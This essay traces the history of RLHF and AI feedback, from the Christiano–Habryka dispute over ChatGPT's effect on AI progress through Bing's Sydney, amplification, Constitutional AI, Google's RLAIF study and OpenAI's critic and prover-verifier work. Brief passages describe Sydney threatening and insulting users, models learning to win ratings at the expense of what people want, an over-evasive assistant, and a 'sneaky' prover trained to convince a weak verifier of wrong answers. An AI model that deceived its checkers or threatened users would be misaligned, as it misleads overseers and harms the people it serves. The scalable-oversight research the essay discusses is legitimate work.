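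The labs that employed designers already differed from the others before the designers did anything. Anthropic is the extreme case, since designers helped found it and nobody can observe the same company without them. DeepMind already had a technical AI safety team in 2017, and a lab with such a team is more likely to hire someone like Irving and then give him people and computing power. Some of his apparent effect may therefore be due to the managers who hired him. DeepMind had the same interest in safety before October 2019 but had not applied human feedback to language models, which suggests that Irving made some difference. But it also had no language model like Gopher then, so comparing the two periods doesn't isolate his effect either.

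Publication dates are also an imprecise guide to when labs adopted a technique. Labs sometimes used one before publishing it. At least four months before Anthropic published its RLHF assistant, Askell and colleagues were already using an interface that showed people two replies and recorded which they chose. OpenAI's customers used early InstructGPT models before the paper came out. A published model may also be far from a product. Glaese and colleagues wrote that Sparrow's rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Differences of one or two months between labs, such as the one between DeepMind and Anthropic, are therefore too small to be meaningful. Meta's gap is too large for publication timing to explain,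 unless Meta had an unpublished RLHF model that it left out of the first LLaMA.

Labs without designers could still use the designers' work, so the gaps between labs measure only the advantage of employing a designer. They do not show how long the labs would have taken if nobody had proposed RLHF for advanced AI. Meta followed OpenAI, and without InstructGPT and ChatGPT it might have kept improving something like BlenderBot for years. The designers' total effect could be much larger than 16 months, even if employing one of them sped up adoption by less than that.

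LaMDA is a better guide than Llama 2 to what labs would have done without the designers, because Google's researchers had read the papers and still chose a different approach. Their approach suggests that the leading chatbots of 2022 would have learned from human ratings and used a model trained to score replies to choose among them. How long the labs would have kept that approach depends on how soon someone would have tried training a chatbot on those scores. The Heidelberg group had already trained a translation system this way in 2018, and the cost of generating dozens of answers to get one good one would have given every company a reason to try it.

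## ChatGPT and the dispute over how much RLHF mattered

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It had 100 million users by January and had grown faster than any earlier internet service, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Christiano published his history of RLHF that month, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged it in the comments. Habryka had argued for about two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI, and he thought ChatGPT had proved him right. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF.

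Their underlying disagreement was about whether safety researchers had done harm by speeding up AI. The answer depends on what labs would have done without those researchers, so the exchange contains unusually direct claims about how replaceable the researchers were, some from a man who had worked with them.

### The two positions

Christiano said that RLHF was going to happen "sooner or later". His group had worked on it before it was a big deal commercially, but he thought others would have done the work once it mattered. He named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would likely have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. He also thought supervised training on good dialogues would have produced a chatbot with a very similar effect on the public.

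Christiano saw two benefits in the early work. It let researchers start sooner on the harder problems that come after RLHF, and it pushed developers toward a clean, flexible method. Otherwise they might have settled for a collection of hacks, with no "knob" for changing what the model is rewarded for. He thought that if a world without RLHF was likely at all, it was one where the hacks worked just as well.

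Habryka said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he doubted that supervised training could have replaced it. He thought good training dialogues would have been much harder to produce and would have given developers less control over details, including whether the chatbot said anything controversial. He considered controversial statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that their biggest problem was that the models behind them were far weaker.

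Habryka also accused safety researchers of defending their work on RLHF inconsistently. He said that in earlier conversations they had claimed it made a difference because RLHF might not have happened otherwise, but now they were arguing that it would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undone, only that it was worth doing earlier. Habryka allowed that he might be misremembering, but the tension he described is real, because if the designers brought RLHF forward by a year, they also brought forward any harm it did.

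Habryka wrote that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on making AI more capable that had built its own RLHF system, and he discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He was wrong about this, since DeepMind had published GopherCite and Sparrow by then. But Irving had gone to DeepMind from OpenAI, so DeepMind was not the independent example that Habryka asked Christiano for. Neither Habryka nor Christiano gave one, and there probably wasn't one yet among the large labs.

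Habryka also counted 1.5 years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and took the delay as a sign that RLHF had been far from inevitable. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, about 29 months before ChatGPT, which seems to strengthen his argument because other labs had almost a year longer to act than he thought. But OpenAI spent part of that time improving the underlying model, and Christiano considered the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, significant. If a chatbot based on the original GPT-3 would have been too weak to attract the public, much of the delay had nothing to do with how hard it was to think of RLHF.

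### Days, weeks and billions of dollars

Christiano later added a footnote to his history with what he called wild guesses about his influence. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

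Habryka began with money. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment in making it more capable, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka worked through the numbers. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He assumed that about 50% of it varied from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on products such as ChatGPT:

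$$\$200\text{–}500 \text{ billion} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = \$50\text{–}125 \text{ billion}$$

ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, which he thought plausible for the most successful AI product so far. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano later conceded that his objection to crediting single events with such large effects was partly a mistake in the arithmetic, because he had simply added the effects up. When causes are independent, some push investment up while others push it down, so it is the squares of their effects that add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each be responsible for $10 billion:

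$$\sqrt{100 \times (\$10 \text{ billion})^2} = \$100 \text{ billion}$$

Christiano also hadn't realized how broadly Habryka was defining investment. Adding $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. He guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that OpenAI would have delayed its arrival by 1 to 4 weeks by not releasing ChatGPT.

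Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly toward general intelligence than most AI spending does, so each dollar would do perhaps three to five times as much harm. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

Another commenter doubted the total. If four large companies each invested $50 billion in a year and spent $2 on equipment for every $1 on salaries, each would have to hire about 55,000 people. He thought $50 billion for the major companies together was more likely, which would make the same $10 billion a fifth of their spending instead of a few percent of everyone's. Much of the calculation depends on this total, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

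| Estimate | Supposed cause | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: a few days | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
| Christiano: 1–4 weeks | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | How much sooner general intelligence arrives |
| Habryka: nearer 8–16 weeks | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | The same |
| Habryka: about $10 billion | ChatGPT | Equivalent extra investment in AI |

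These estimates all concern AI progress as a whole, not how much sooner labs adopted RLHF because of its designers. The designers could have sped up adoption by two years while bringing powerful AI only a few days closer, because tuning a model is a small part of what makes AI advance. ChatGPT could also have brought general intelligence forward by four months even if someone else would have supplied RLHF in the same week. Christiano's "a few days" is therefore not an estimate of how replaceable he was. Neither he nor Habryka said when labs would have adopted RLHF without its designers.

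Christiano suggested a better way to count the money, which was to ask how much of it had arrived early and by how long. He thought the public would have noticed the progress in language models eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Bringing $10 billion of investment forward by four months makes much less difference than attracting $10 billion that would otherwise never have been invested.

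### Two ways of tuning the same kind of model

The disagreement about supervised training is easier to check, because OpenAI sold developers one version of GPT-3.5 trained by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated examples (text-davinci-002) and another trained by RLHF (text-davinci-003). Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested "real but modest" effects on similar tasks. Others who had used both models agreed that reinforcement learning helped, but not dramatically.

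The 73% preference for the full InstructGPT model over its supervised version could still reflect only a modest advantage, because a preference rate measures how often people like one answer better, not how much better they think it is. A model that is slightly more helpful in almost every answer can win most comparisons and still feel nearly the same to use.

The comparison also doesn't exclude human feedback, because OpenAI used human ratings to select examples for text-davinci-002, though not to train a reward model. OpenAI made the model after years of working with labelers, so it is a poor guide to what the company would have built without Christiano and Irving. The comparison does suggest that once a lab has good ratings, the reward model and reinforcement learning add a moderate amount.

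People who built or teach the method give it more weight. Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, called the reward model "the really critical piece of our method" in a podcast interview with Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI systems. He was describing how the method works, and his remark doesn't establish how much worse the product would have been with a different method. Lambert is more specific in his lecture slides, where he says reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on a whole response and on how good responses differ from bad ones. He says this makes the model more flexible and engaging, though it still needs supervised fine-tuning as a foundation.

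Contrasts of this kind should help most with preventing bad answers, because supervised training on good examples leaves them out. One commenter guessed that RLHF was only slightly better than supervised training at producing good responses but much better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, added that average scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to how a model will behave with hostile users. If they are right, RLHF could have made a large difference to whether companies were willing to offer a chatbot to the public, even though the difference between the two davinci models was modest.

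Nobody in the exchange had good data on how much RLHF mattered. One commenter reported that text-davinci-002 had done poorly in his own small Turing tests, but ChatGPT seemed to him much better at dialogue on the day it came out. However, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT specifically for conversation, and another user thought it kept track of long exchanges better, so his impression doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

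### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023 Habryka thought he had found the missing evidence. Microsoft had begun letting people try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, was built on an OpenAI model. It was soon insulting users, arguing with them about the date, and sometimes threatening them.

In *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong discussion from that month, Gwern guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on dialogues, without RLHF. He reasoned that Microsoft had only about two and a half months after ChatGPT's release to get a product ready, and that RLHF is hard to set up quickly. Sydney also repeated itself in the way that GPT models do before RLHF. Its behavior got worse in long arguments, as expected of a model that imitates dialogues and has never learned to recover once a conversation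 goes wrong. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, described the safety work at length and mentioned fine-tuning, simulated conversations and classifiers that flag harmful text, but not RLHF.

Habryka argued that if this guess was correct, Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and the result was "economically unviable". The choice of method would then have decided whether there was a product at all. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF.

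More has since come out, though it does not quite settle how Microsoft trained Sydney:

- In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4.
- The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a version of GPT-4 that needed more training. Jacob Roach of Digital Trends wrote that the warnings had held up, since Microsoft soon had to limit the number of responses in a session, and relaxed the limit only slowly as it refined the model.
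- Also in March 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the project at Microsoft, said that an update to Bing used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This shows that Microsoft had RLHF models by then, but not whether the original Sydney was one.
- A later article in the New Yorker, which relied heavily on people at Microsoft, describes hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, and calls this RLHF. It doesn't make clear whether they did so before or after the public release.

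Gwern added a note that his guess had been "confirmed", but Microsoft confirmed only the part about GPT-4. The claim that Sydney lacked RLHF is still an inference from OpenAI's warning and Sydney's behavior, and the New Yorker's account is some evidence against it. Sydney probably had little or no RLHF when Microsoft released it, but botched RLHF could have produced similar behavior.

Some of Sydney's character may also have been intentional or inherited. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to Microsoft, Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which the company had been testing in India since late 2020. A user there posted hostile replies from it on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, although Fortune could not confirm that they were authentic. In a 2026 podcast interview with swyx, according to an automatic summary by Summify, Parakhin said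 that the personality was deliberate and drew on his experience with a digital assistant at the Russian company Yandex. Microsoft presumably didn't want threats, but a chatbot designed to have a personality can go wrong in more ways than a bland one.

Even if Microsoft used no RLHF, Sydney is a poor guide to what supervised training can do. One commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, which were trained without RLHF, didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Sydney also retrieved live web pages, including articles about its own outbursts, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. And Microsoft was in a hurry because ChatGPT existed. In a world without RLHF, it would have had more time to write good training dialogues. Habryka agreed that poor data could explain the problem but was skeptical, and he offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft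 tried to fix it with supervised training alone.

The bet could hardly have been settled, because Microsoft was using RLHF within weeks. Habryka's prediction therefore seems to have come true, but Microsoft had OpenAI as a partner and ChatGPT as a model to copy, so its choice is weak evidence of whether it would have found RLHF unaided. "Economically unviable" turned out to be too strong, since Microsoft kept the service running with shorter conversations. Sydney does support the narrower claim that careless supervised training of a very capable model can embarrass a large company, and that RLHF was the most readily available remedy.

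### How ChatGPT came about

Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's staff were unsure it would succeed. In an article on the site techyes (2024), members of the team recall seeing chatbots as a neglected area of machine learning with no successful precedents. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a language model that had generated false research. Because ChatGPT had obvious limitations, the team discussed releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Schulman argued for keeping it general. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development and would have made a more capable chatbot.

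OpenAI had finished InstructGPT by early 2022, so it had used RLHF for most of a year before it released a chatbot to the public. RLHF therefore can't explain why ChatGPT came out in November 2022 rather than the spring before or after. The timing depended on the people who chose a general chatbot over a tool for meetings and decided not to wait. Had they decided otherwise, ChatGPT would have come out later, if at all.

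Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to access. Anyone could easily try it, and OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, whereas earlier models were designed for developers. Few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so the surprise spread quickly. Others in the discussion made the same point, noting that developers already had access to instruction-following versions of GPT-3.5, which hadn't caused similar excitement. One of them thought a chatbot made from imitation, clever prompts and a few hacks would have impressed journalists and investors about as much.

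Journalists at the time often credited RLHF with ChatGPT's success. In a 2023 press article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023), the reporter wrote that RLHF, more than any other advance, had turned chatbots from a curiosity into mainstream technology. But the article describes workers rating the chatbot's answers, showing it how to respond and correcting its mistakes, and the last two are ordinary supervised training. People who credit "RLHF" often mean all the human work that went into improving the model, much of which a lab could have done without a reward model.

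The interface probably explains most of why so many people tried ChatGPT, but not why OpenAI could keep it open to the public. Habryka observed that users of 4chan, a forum known for pranks and abuse, had been playing with ChatGPT for some time with far less disastrous results than when they got access to Sydney. If ChatGPT had gone wrong even slightly more often while millions of strangers tried to provoke it, OpenAI might have taken it offline, as Meta did with Galactica. RLHF likely helped OpenAI more with keeping ChatGPT online than with attracting users, though a supervised model with good filters might have stayed online as well.

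### Would Schulman have done it anyway?

Christiano's strongest evidence that he was replaceable was Schulman. In a 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Patel introduced Schulman as having led the creation of ChatGPT. According to Christiano, Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and would have moved to language models even without RLHF, because GPT-3 worked so much better than other kinds of model. The two also had similar taste in research. Christiano's group already used Schulman's reinforcement learning algorithm, so Schulman would have been among the people best prepared to combine the parts.

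Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman was himself motivated by safety. Habryka guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him it was clearing the way for commercial AI. Christiano doubted this and said that Schulman wanted to make useful things. The public record fits both descriptions. Schulman argued for a general-purpose chatbot when colleagues preferred a less risky project. He later left OpenAI, and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI listed him as a researcher at Anthropic when he came to speak about building ChatGPT. The talk's announced topics were conversational fine-tuning, alignment problems and deploying a model at scale, which he evidently saw as parts of one job.

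Christiano has the better case on whether labs needed the particular people who designed RLHF in advance. To answer that, we only need to know whether Schulman would have done the work without them, for whatever reason. Schulman's motives matter only for the larger question behind Habryka's objection, which is what AI companies would have done if nobody in them had worried about advanced AI. His example doesn't help answer that question.

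But Christiano's example also implies a delay. Schulman turned to language models after GPT-3, so he would have started in the second half of 2020 at the earliest, about two years after Irving's team. With GPT-3 already available, he would not have had to wait for better models, but he would still have had to learn how to work with labelers or hire people who knew. A delay of several months to a little over a year seems more likely than no delay or the full two years, assuming he used a reward model and did not stop at supervised fine-tuning.

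### Leaving it to the product teams

One participant in a related discussion suggested that if companies were going to need RLHF anyway, safety researchers should perhaps have left it to them, though he said he had not thought about it much. In his view, any company will train its AI to do what the company wants, so its product teams have to learn how to use human feedback. People worry about AI risk because they expect this training not to be enough. Since there are few safety researchers, he argued, they should spend their time on the ways RLHF might fail. For example, a model may learn to do whatever makes people rate it highly instead of what they want.

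Another participant accepted this as a general rule but gave some exceptions. If RLHF helps enough with alignment, it can be worth doing even when others are likely to do it too. Safety researchers may also try versions that a product team would not bother with. For example, Redwood Research, a safety organization, had tried to get its reward model's error rate far below what most products would need. He also pointed out that ten years earlier, people had despaired of writing human values into a reward function by hand. If it now seemed obvious that companies would learn the reward from people, that was partly because someone had shown that it could work.

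A harsher critic told Christiano that if people would have done RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. He said the critic's logic implied that scaling up language models would make no difference to the arrival of general intelligence either, since someone would eventually have scaled them for other reasons.

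He is right that "anyway" leaves out the important questions of when and in what form. But the defense then depends on how large the difference was and whether anyone used the time gained. The objection Christiano found most convincing was that safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF in the meantime and worked on approaches suited to smaller models, since debate and the other methods meant to build on RLHF needed larger models than he had expected. Starting early on RLHF gave them practice with labelers, reward models and reinforcement learning, but for several years they could do less with it than he had planned.

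## AI feedback: from amplification to models that grade models

AI feedback was one of the methods Christiano had hoped to build on top of RLHF. Anthropic published a full version of it in December 2022, nine months after OpenAI published InstructGPT. The timing fits the designers' plans, since Christiano had been describing machines that evaluate other machines since 2016. But a lab could also have adopted AI feedback just to save time and money, without any theory of alignment, because by 2022 a language model could compare two answers in seconds for a fraction of a contractor's pay.

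### Help for a judge who cannot judge alone

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned amplification into a working training procedure. The paper was motivated by tasks such as designing a transit system, where a person can neither show the model a good answer nor reliably recognize one.

They called the person H, the model X, and the team made up of the person and several copies of the model Amplify^H(X). Four processes run at the same time:

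1. H takes a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of X answer these, and H combines their answers into a final one.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H's share of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give the team's final answers directly, without breaking up the question.

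At first X answers at random and can't help H, so it learns only the simple answers that H can find alone. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns from those answers too.

The experiments used five toy problems. In one, the model was given a table that maps each of 64 numbers to another, and had to find where a number leads after up to 64 jumps. A question about 40 jumps can be split into two questions about 20 jumps, with the second starting where the first ends. A hand-written program, rather than people, split the questions, so the experiments didn't test whether people can break up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of solved questions.

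H′ is the part of this scheme closest to later AI feedback, because it is a model that replaces a person to save labor. In the discussion of his 2023 history, Christiano recalled that his group had also talked about a further step, in which a model might eventually predict human judgments so well that developers could use its predictions without collecting new labels. That is a fair description of RLAIF, but Christiano wrote it after Anthropic had published the method. His recollection is still believable, because the idea is a small extension of H′ and of the evaluator in his essay *Efficient feedback*.

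Leike's 2018 research program included recursive reward modeling, which he and his colleagues considered a form of amplification that uses a reward model instead of imitation. The user trains a first system with an ordinary reward model, and that system then helps the user judge the next one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so helpers trained earlier summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. This works only if each helper's task is easier than writing the novel. Leike and his colleagues did not know whether small mistakes by the early helpers would grow into large ones.

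They also compared it to statements in logic, an analogy they took from the debate proposal. Ordinary reward modeling resembles the first of these two statements, and adding one helper gives the second:

$$\exists x \; \varphi(x) \qquad\qquad \exists x \, \forall y \; \varphi(x, y)$$

In the first, the system must find an answer x that the user approves. In the second, the user must still approve x after hearing any response y from the helper. If the helper is a critic, a good answer is one the user still approves after hearing any criticism of it.

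Both proposals were meant to help people make judgments they could not make alone. Labs adopted a form of AI feedback that neither proposal included, in which a language model reads a list of rules and chooses between two answers by itself.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's researchers began with an assistant that they had trained by RLHF to be helpful and nothing else. It would help with almost anything, including crimes. In *Constitutional AI* they made it harmless without asking anyone to label harmful replies:

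1. **Critique and revision.** The assistant answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers then told it to criticize its answer according to a written principle and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They did this four times for each prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles. In the wifi example, the assistant first recommended a hacking app, then criticized this as an invasion of privacy, and finally advised against it.
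2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
3. **Labels from a model.** The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Another model, usually one with only pretraining, saw both replies and one of a second set of 16 principles, and chose the better reply.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these choices, mixed with 135,296 human choices about helpfulness, and then trained the assistant against it as in ordinary RLHF.

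The labels in the third step are probabilities. If the judging model assigns p_A to option A and p_B to option B, the reward model learns to predict

$$t = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

With p_A = 0.3 and p_B = 0.1, the label is a 75% preference for A. This worked much better than recording a plain win for A. When the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing, its labels were always near 0% or 100%. These labels made the assistant's replies extreme, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

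Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human labels for harm. The new assistant almost never dodged a question, whereas the earlier one often refused to discuss controversial topics and could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. But the comparison was biased toward the new method, because the workers who supplied the human labels had picked the less harmful reply, which rewarded evasion. For the new tests, the researchers asked workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have produced an equally good assistant, so the result doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do.

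Some parts of the procedure also mattered less than you would expect from its name. Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores of the revised answers, though the researchers believed it made the answers more varied. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they revised their answers without writing a critique first. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and replied to most of the hostile prompts by telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

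Before training anything, the researchers had checked whether models were good enough to judge replies. They wrote 217 difficult comparisons to add to 221 easier ones, on which models already chose the better reply well over 90% of the time. On the combined set, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did nearly as well when it reasoned in writing as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The trend suggested that somewhat larger models would catch up. This is the best available evidence of when models became good enough to provide AI feedback, and it suggests a date of about 2022.

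### What Anthropic owed to the earlier designs

Dario Amodei co-wrote the amplification paper and the debate proposal, and later *Constitutional AI*. He helped lead the development of the reinforcement learning software and took part in the conversations that produced the ideas. *Constitutional AI* thanks Christiano for discussions and cites amplification and debate as specific proposals for scaling supervision, its term for using AI to get more out of a small amount of human oversight. Scaling supervision is the first of the four reasons it gives for the project. The others are to stop the assistant from being evasive, to make its principles visible, and to avoid collecting new labels every time the researchers changed their goals.

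But the statement of contributions credits the main ideas to Jared Kaplan, who developed them in discussion with Yuntao Bai and Amanda Askell. Bai then designed and ran most of the experiments. None of the three had co-written the 2018 proposals. The statement doesn't explain where Kaplan got the idea of letting models do the rating. He had led the work on scaling laws, so he knew better than most people how quickly models were improving, and that alone could have suggested it.

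The researchers also named three other projects with methods very similar to their first stage. One came from OpenAI's alignment team. Ethan Perez, who also worked on Anthropic's project, co-authored another, on training models with written feedback. Several groups were therefore asking models to criticize and correct text at about the same time.

The designers clearly influenced the purpose of Anthropic's work, since the stated aim is theirs and one of them ran the company, but their influence on the mechanism is harder to establish. A model that chooses between two replies according to a written rule is much simpler than Amplify^H(X), and someone who had never heard of amplification could have got the idea from the instructions labs already gave human raters.

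### Google's cheaper labels

Google took up AI feedback in September 2023 for a more ordinary reason, the expense of human labels. Its paper *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) cited Anthropic's paper as the first to explore RLAIF, and noted that Anthropic had not directly compared AI feedback with human feedback. It also cited the 2017 experiment on learning from human preferences, but not the papers on amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling.

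The researchers used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model to label pairs of answers, then trained a much smaller version on the labels as a reward model. They used whichever prompt worked best for each task. For summaries, they gave the larger model detailed instructions like those for a human rater and had it reason in writing before choosing. For helpful dialogue, they asked only which reply was better, again with written reasoning. For harmlessness, they showed it two worked examples before asking a simple question. Because the order of the answers tends to affect a model's choice, the larger model judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on human labels, and people then judged the outputs.

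| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI feedback in the table is statistically significant. In a separate test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of replies harmless after training with AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% after supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They found that combining the two kinds of label gave no improvement over human labels alone.

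Label quality depended heavily on the size of the labeling model. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 78% of the time, a medium one 74%, and the smallest 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers compared the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in OpenAI's summarization data. This comparison slightly favors the model, because they had tested it only on pairs where the human rater was confident. Even so, a lab with a large model could save most of its labeling budget, while one with only small models would have had poor labels.

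The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model. In this version the judging model gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, and the reward is based on the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the answer gets 7.4, which the researchers then rescaled to between −1 and 1. People preferred summaries from the model trained directly on these scores 60% of the time over summaries from one trained using a reward model based on the same judge's labels. For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the model before training, and people still preferred the trained model to the supervised one 66% of the time.

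Google had trained its AI judges to follow instructions, but had not used reinforcement learning. A lab could therefore have had a usable AI judge even if nobody had developed RLHF, although it would still have needed reinforcement learning to train another model on the judge's scores.

Google's experiment is the clearest sign that cost was enough reason to try AI feedback. None of its authors is a designer, and they didn't appeal to the problem of supervising systems more capable than people. But they had read about the method in Anthropic's paper, so the experiment can't show when Google would have tried it on its own.

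### Critics at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Leike's team stayed much closer to the 2018 designs. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) wanted to help people judge work that is hard to check, and traced the idea to amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. They trained models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries, without using reinforcement learning. For example, one summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique was that the kingdom is in a video game.

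Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. The critiques also made them 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries written to mislead them. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models were getting better at explaining all the flaws they could detect, which is a problem if people depend on those explanations.

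OpenAI applied the idea to computer code two years later. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and knowing where a bug was made it much easier to tell which critique had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic by RLHF.

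Contractors preferred the critic's comments to human comments 63% of the time on mistakes models had made naturally, and more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

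The personnel history supports a line of descent here. Leike is the last author of both papers, though he had left OpenAI before the second appeared. Nat McAleese and Maja Trębacz, two of the second paper's main authors, had worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, which Irving helped supervise. Trębacz had also commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper. The people working on AI feedback at the three labs formed a small network, with designers near its center.

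Cost is a weaker explanation for this work than for Google's. A person still makes the judgment and now has to read the critiques too, so the labels improve but don't necessarily get cheaper. But software companies would pay for a program that finds bugs even if it didn't help supervise AI, and product teams would probably have built one as soon as models were good enough.

In 2024, OpenAI also developed methods that resemble Anthropic's more closely. In rule-based rewards, a language model checks replies against short statements about desired and undesired behavior, and the results contribute to the reward. In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about the text of OpenAI's safety policies before it answers, and another model with access to those policies grades the answers.

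A further project, OpenAI's prover-verifier games from 2024, set a strong GPT-4 model against a much weaker one on elementary school math problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, the strong model alternated between two roles. It earned rewards for convincing the weaker model of correct solutions in its helpful role and of wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The weaker model gradually learned to spot subtle mistakes. People checking solutions made nearly twice as many errors when the model had been trained only to be correct as when it had been trained this way. Like debate, the method has an adversary and a weak judge, but its rewards depend on knowing the right answer.

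Press reports in 2025 claimed that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", a model that checks and grades another model's answers by looking things up in various sources. Some readers connected it with the company's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI has not confirmed these reports or any link between the verifier and the prover-verifier games. Even if the reports are accurate, models grading other models were too common by 2025 for this one to be good evidence that any particular researchers influenced OpenAI.

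### What cost would have brought about

Researchers outside the designers' circle were replacing paid people with models in several ways. In December 2022, the same month as Anthropic's paper, Yizhong Wang and colleagues published Self-Instruct, in which GPT-3 writes new instructions and answers that developers then use to fine-tune it. This saves money on demonstrations rather than ratings, but the motive is similar. At about the same time, Minae Kwon and colleagues used a language model to produce rewards for reinforcement learning, in work that Lee and colleagues cite. By mid-2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues were using GPT-4 to grade chatbots on a benchmark because human evaluation was slow and expensive.

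The benchmark judges are especially relevant because, as Lambert observes, the same setup can label training data and evaluate finished models. A team that has built a judge to test its chatbots has already done most of the work needed to train them with it. Without the designers, some lab would probably have used AI feedback in 2023, which would make their lead time less than a year, and possibly only a few months. In the simple model of timing, they had a design (I) well before models were ready (R), but the early start made little difference because the remaining work was easy. Anthropic already had the reward models and the training software, and needed only a prompt to change the source of the labels.

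This estimate could be too low. Zheng's group and Google's both did their work after ChatGPT had raised demand for better chatbots, and both could read Anthropic's paper. If RLHF had come later, fewer labs would have had expensive preference labels to replace.

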